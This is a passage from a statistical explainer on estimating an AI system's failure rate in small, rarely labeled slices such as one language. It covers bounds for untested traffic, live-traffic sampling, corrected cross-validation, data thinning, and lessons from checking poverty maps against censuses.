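The regression had learned how scores on a few questions related to overall scores among weaker models, and that relationship didn't hold for stronger ones. Four times as many answers from the new model hardly helped. The method in the last row works much like prediction-powered inference and uses the earlier models' results to make the predictions. It beat the simple average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by only about 13% with 50 questions, and the advantage nearly vanished with 200. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern in a similar test, where every method except the corrected one did worse than the average over random questions.

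These results are for whole benchmarks, and a correction would be much noisier on a slice with 20 labels. But a developer who uses the last release to predict the next one's failure rate in L faces the same danger. Zhang and colleagues found that prediction errors tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from the earlier models' pattern. With few graded answers from the new model in L, the developer may not notice that the pattern has changed.

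### A bound for untested traffic

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still bound the failure rate. Suppose a share $u$ of deployed conversations is of a kind she never tested, and the rest fail at a rate $r$. If the untested kind fails at an unknown rate $s$, the overall rate is

$$\theta=(1-u)\,r+u\,s .$$

Since $s$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$(1-u)\,r\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;(1-u)\,r+u .$$

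If 10% of use is untested and the system fails in 5% of the rest, its overall failure rate is at least 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, if it never fails in untested use, and at most 4.5% + 10%, or 14.5%, if it always does. The gap between these limits equals the untested share, so labeling more cases of the kind already tested can't narrow it. To guarantee an overall rate below 10%, the evaluator would have to reduce the untested share to about 5%.

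Labeling even a few conversations from the untested part can greatly reduce the upper bound on the overall failure rate. If 29 random conversations from that part contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, and the overall upper bound falls from 14.5% to about 5.5%. Labeling 29 more ordinary chats would add little to a test that already had hundreds of them.

The bound assumes that $r$ still holds for the tested kinds, so it doesn't cover a model update. It also requires the evaluator to recognize which conversations are of untested kinds. She can do that without grading them, but if she files a new kind of medical question under "medical" and treats it as tested, the bound will be too narrow.

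### Sampling live traffic

Supporters of direct estimates address distribution shift more simply, by continuing to draw new random samples of deployed conversations. Kawano and colleagues point out that an estimate for a specific set of conversations, such as those from one month, needs no assumption about any wider population, so it stays valid even if users, outcomes or the system changed before that month. But the conversations must be selected at random, as their experiment with oversampled rejected responses showed.

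Random labels from each month's traffic give an unbiased estimate of that month's failure rate, but they are slow to reveal a change in a rare slice. If slice L has 2% of the traffic, 1,000 random labels a month include about 20 from L. Pooling a year of labels would give about 240, but if an update raised L's failure rate from 5% to 15% in the last month, the average for the year would be only 5.8%. An estimate from the last month's labels alone would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about 140 labels from before the update and 140 from after it. At 20 a month, the second set would take seven months to collect, and another update might arrive before then. Oversampling L shortens the wait if L has enough conversations.

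Practical problems can also spoil the sample. In a NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collect such problems from three workshops and 87 papers. A random sample requires a complete list of conversations, but companies often spread their logs over several systems, and employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Developers also often lack information about who their users are, so even with a perfectly random sample, an evaluator may not know which conversations came from women over 80.

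Privacy may prevent graders from reading some of the conversations in the sample. The bound for untested traffic applies here too. If an evaluator draws 100 conversations, is allowed to read only 80 and finds 4 failures, the failure rate in the full sample is between 4% and 24%. If she ignores the 20 unread conversations and reports 5%, she assumes that the system fails as often for people who withhold their conversations as for everyone else.

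Rao and colleagues report that trusted grades may also arrive late, cost too much or never become available. User feedback is cheaper, but a participant in the workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Other participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. If grading takes six weeks and the vendor updates the model every month, each estimate describes a version that has already been replaced.

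A developer can avoid some of this delay by running a new version on a random sample of recent conversations before releasing it. If graders score the old and new answers to the same messages, any difference comes from the model, not from a change in the mix of questions. But people wrote these messages to the old version. In a long conversation, a different first answer would have led to different follow-up questions, and users may bring new kinds of problems to an assistant that seems more capable. The developer can measure those effects only by releasing the new version, perhaps to a small random group of users first, and sampling again.

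## How can an estimate be checked when the truth is unknown?

The evaluator now has four estimates of the failure rate in L: 15% from L's own labels, 7.7% after shrinkage toward the average, 9.5% with web text as a predictor, and 11.5% with an AI judge. To choose among them, she would like to know how far each method tends to be from the truth, but she can compare them only with the 20 labels she has already used.

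### A noisy yardstick

Checking estimates against new labels is fairer than reusing the labels that produced them. Reuse favors any method that fits the noise in those labels, and direct estimation always scores best because it is compared with its own estimates. New labels avoid this problem but are noisy too. The table gives average squared errors, in squared percentage points, for the example of 20 languages, with 20 original labels and 20 new ones for each.

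| Method | Apparent error, same labels | Apparent error, new labels | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels only | 0 | 47.5 | 23.8 |
| Shrinkage | 17.2 | 30.3 | 6.5 |
| 5% for every language | 32.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |

When estimates are checked against the same labels that produced them, direct estimation looks best but is the worst method. Checking against new labels ranks the methods correctly, but every measured error is too high by 23.8, the sampling variance of the new direct estimates. Subtracting 23.8 gives the true error. However, this check requires setting labels aside, and an evaluator with 40 per language would rather use all 40 to estimate the failure rates.

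### Splitting the labels into folds

Cross-validation uses every label for both purposes. The evaluator divides each language's 20 labels at random into five folds of four. She fits the model without one fold, compares its estimates with the direct estimates from that fold, and repeats this for the other four. If $\hat\theta_i^{(-k)}$ is a method's estimate for slice $i$ without fold $k$, and $y_i^{(k)}$ is the direct estimate from fold $k$ alone, the naive score is

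$$\text{naive}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat\theta_i^{(-k)}-y_i^{(k)}\big)^2 .$$

A direct estimate from four conversations is extremely noisy, so this score greatly overstates every method's error. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, correct it for the noise that the splitting creates:

$$\text{adjusted}_i=\text{naive}_i-\hat v_i+2\hat c_i .$$

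Here $\hat v_i$ is the variance of the estimates from the five folds around their average. The covariance $\hat c_i$ between the fold estimates and the method's estimates is usually negative, because a failure in one fold is missing from the other four.

Splitting the data can't correct for an unlucky sample. L had three failures in 20, and however she splits them, the folds average 15%. If L's true rate is 5%, methods that stay close to 15% will look better than they are. Dong and Li prove that a single sample isn't enough to determine the size of this bias, but they derive a bound for it. They call a comparison inconclusive if the two methods' scores differ by less than the bound.

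Kawano and colleagues estimate the remaining bias instead. With $D_i$ as the sampling variance of the full direct estimate $y_i$, and $\hat\theta_i$ as the method's estimate from all the labels, their score is

$$\text{debiased}_i=\text{adjusted}_i-D_i+2\,\text{Cov}(y_i,\hat\theta_i) .$$

For a Fay–Herriot estimate, the covariance is the remaining variance $g_iD_i$, which the model provides. The next table shows the average each score would have in the 20-language example if the evaluator knew the variances. The true errors are for estimates based on 16 labels, because each fit leaves out four.

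| Method | True error | Naive | Adjusted | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels only | 29.7 | 148.4 | 5.9 | 29.7 |
| Shrinkage | 6.9 | 125.7 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% for every language | 9.0 | 127.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |

The naive score ranks the methods correctly but implies a typical error of 11 points for shrinkage, when the true figure is 2.6. The adjusted score ranks direct estimation first, when it should be last. An evaluator who used Dong and Li's bound would not act on that ranking, because the bound for direct estimation and shrinkage is about 76, far more than the difference of 14 between them.

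The debiased score is much closer to the truth, though slightly too high for shrinkage. It relies on the assumption that fits without one fold center on the fit to all the data, but shrinkage gives L's own data a weight of 0.23 with 16 labels and 0.27 with all of them. That small difference makes shrinkage score level with the constant estimate, so with one real sample the choice between them would be nearly random.

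### How well the scores choose

Kawano and colleagues tested their score on the PRISM ratings of chatbot responses. They drew 100 samples and, for each one, used several validation procedures to choose among seven methods, including direct estimates and prediction-powered smoothing. Two of the procedures split the labels into separate sets for fitting and scoring, then refitted the chosen method to all the labels. Errors are in points on the 100-point satisfaction scale. The rank correlation is 1 when a procedure ranks all seven methods correctly.

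| Procedure | Typical error of the chosen method | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error as a multiple of the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Even split | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| 80% for fitting, 20% for scoring | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Choosing by naive cross-validation worked as well as choosing by the debiased score. But the naive score overstated the error, which a developer would use to judge whether she had enough labels. She would believe that her estimates were typically off by about 6 points when they were off by 1.5, and might pay for labels she didn't need.

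However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the two splits, because Kawano and colleagues scored them without correcting for the bias. Dong and Li point out that when the scoring sample is independent, subtracting its known sampling variance removes that bias. Under Dong and Li's own procedure, every comparison in this test was inconclusive.

Even the debiased score can be quite inaccurate in a single sample. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, the debiased estimate of the chosen method's typical error was 1.1 points, but the true value was about 1.5. The slices also had far more labels than L, about 108 each, so a single fold held about as many labels as L has in total.

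### When only summaries exist

Cross-validation requires the individual grades. An outside evaluator may have only a table of failure rates and standard errors, perhaps because the conversations are private. Data thinning makes two independent estimates out of each published one by adding random noise. If the direct estimate $y_i$ is normally distributed with known variance $D_i$, the evaluator picks a training share $\epsilon$ and draws

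$$y_i^{(1)}\sim N\big(\epsilon y_i,\ \epsilon(1-\epsilon)D_i\big),\qquad y_i^{(2)}=y_i-y_i^{(1)} .$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.6. For L's 15%, the draw has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If the draw is 10.2, the other part is 4.8. Dividing the two parts by 0.6 and 0.4 gives estimates of 17% and 12%, which are as precise as estimates from 12 and 8 separate conversations. The added noise exactly cancels the sampling error that the two parts would otherwise share. The evaluator fits each model to the first set of estimates, compares the results with the second set, and subtracts the second set's variance, $D_i/(1-\epsilon)$.

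In their paper on data thinning, Kawano and colleagues recommend a training share of 0.5 to 0.7 and about five repetitions. A lower share favors models that are too simple, because the training estimates are too noisy to support a complex one. A much higher share leaves too little information for comparing the models.

Data thinning was tested on employment rates in 281 areas of California. The model could use between 3 and 60 geographic patterns, and 15 gave the most accurate estimates. Across three sample sizes, the number chosen by data thinning was typically off by 7.2 patterns. The number chosen by DIC, a standard criterion that scores a model on the data used to fit it and adds a penalty for complexity, was typically off by 8.3. But with the smallest samples DIC did better, with a typical error of 7.0 patterns compared with 9.2 for data thinning.

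Data thinning is also unreliable for slices like M, whose estimated variance is zero. Both parts then equal exactly 0%, which looks like confirmation. Even with a better variance estimate, thinning would be unreliable because the number of failures in 20 conversations is far from normally distributed.

### Checks against a census

Official statisticians can sometimes check an estimate against the true value. *Using Census and Survey Data to Estimate Poverty and Inequality* (Tarozzi and Deaton, 2009) examined a method that, according to Corral and colleagues, was the World Bank's default for poverty maps for over 15 years. Because most developing countries' censuses don't ask about income, the method uses a household survey to estimate how income depends on facts such as schooling and housing, then predicts income for every household in the census. Some of these maps had high reported precision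 for areas of a few thousand people, and governments used such estimates to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars.

Tarozzi and Deaton show that the method needs an assumption they call area homogeneity. If $x$ describes a household, then

$$p(\text{income}\mid x,\ \text{small area})=p(\text{income}\mid x,\ \text{whole region}) .$$

They argue that this is unlikely to hold. The same schooling earns different wages in different local labor markets, and the link between owning a bicycle and a family's wealth depends on whether the land is suitable for cycling.

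A language model evaluation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an evaluator uses a regression fitted to all 20 languages to predict failures in 10,000 ungraded conversations in L from their length and topic. Random variation between individual conversations adds a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But adding more conversations would not reduce a between-slice standard deviation of 3 points, and an interval that ignored it would extend 0.4 points on either side of the estimate when it should extend about 6.

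Mexico's 2000 census did record income, so Tarozzi and Deaton could draw artificial surveys from it, make estimates for small areas and compare them with the census. The estimates were informative, but the coverage of their intervals was often far from the nominal level. A similar check in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais found coverage close to nominal, so good coverage in one place doesn't guarantee it in another. *How good a map?*, which used a census of rural Mexican communities, found that the estimates were very stable but their precision depended on the simulation method.

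Later checks mostly compared methods with one another. *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?* found that all the small area methods it tested improved the estimates, and that transforming the income data to fit the model's assumptions could reduce the error considerably. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) used full censuses from four countries and found that three machine learning methods all beat the traditional linear mixed model.

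*Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez, 2023) found that the usual check, comparing poverty maps with direct survey estimates, could lead analysts to choose the wrong method. Machine-learning maps could rival traditional ones when they were built with good data. But the version closest to existing practice, which used only public geographic data, did poorly when compared with the true poverty rates.

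An AI evaluator can grade every available conversation in one language, hide all but 20 of the grades, and see how close each method comes to the full result. The language should be a rare one. English is easier to grade in bulk, but accurate estimates in English would be little evidence about whether L resembles the other languages.

### What a good score can hide

Most of these scores are averages over slices. Suppose L's true failure rate is 15% and the other 19 languages are ordinary. The average squared error across all 20 languages would be about 9 squared percentage points for shrinkage and 26 for direct estimates. A perfect validation procedure would therefore choose shrinkage, even though its estimate for L would average about half the true rate.

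Dong and Li found a milder case of this in a 2024 survey of women's literacy in Zambia. The comparison between a Fay–Herriot model and a model of individual responses was inconclusive overall. But in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, the second model shrank the estimates too much and did worse by more than the error bound. Giving those provinces more weight could have changed the overall result. An evaluator should therefore set the languages' weights before seeing the scores, and look at each language's score as well as the average.

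A separate score for L would be almost useless. Each fold has four conversations, so its failure rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and because L has only three failures, at least two of the five folds have none. For M, every fold has a failure rate of 0% and the estimated sampling variance is zero, so the direct estimate of 0% gets a perfect score. Computing the variance from a predicted failure rate avoids this false certainty but doesn't add information.

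A good score also applies only to the period of the test, because this month's labels can't reflect an update made next month.

### Cheap stress tests

An evaluator can also test a pooled model by leaving out whole languages and predicting them from the rest, as researchers did with the mathematics problems in 15 languages. This shows how well the regression would work for a language with no labels, but it is a poor way to decide how much to shrink. When L is left out, shrinkage and the constant estimate both predict 5%, so they score the same for L. In all 50 of Dong and Li's simulated surveys of Zambian provinces, leaving out whole provinces favored a model that shrank far too much, while their adjusted score rejected that model.

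The test is more useful for choosing predictors. Ashmead and Slud used it on models for the Voting Rights Act. In their three examples, the models predicted the share of citizens in places left out of the fitting, and the weighted squared error was two to six times as large with two predictors as with five. They compared the direct estimates with the regression's predictions, not the shrunken estimates. In a large slice, the shrunken estimate is close to the direct one however bad the regression is.

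They also describe a check that simulates data from the fitted model. The evaluator adds up the squared gaps between the direct estimates and the regression's predictions, then does the same for many simulated data sets. If the real total is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the slices differ more than the model allows. With 20 languages, the check would probably miss a single bad one, because a true rate of 15% in L would add about 130 squared points to a total that varies by about 200 by chance.

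Changing the prior takes only minutes. L's estimate ranged from 5.4% to 11.0% as the assumed between-slice standard deviation increased from 1 to 6 points. If a decision about L changes within that range, it depends more on the prior than on the data.

The best use of a small budget is to label more cases where the direct and shrunken estimates disagree most. Suppose that L and one other language each had three failures in 20, and the evaluator grades 100 new conversations in each. The 200 conversations should contain about 16 failures, give or take 6, if the beta-binomial model is right, and about 30 if the direct estimates are right. The model's prediction already accounts for her choosing these two languages because their failure rates looked high, so a total near 30 would be evidence that the model shrinks the estimates too much.
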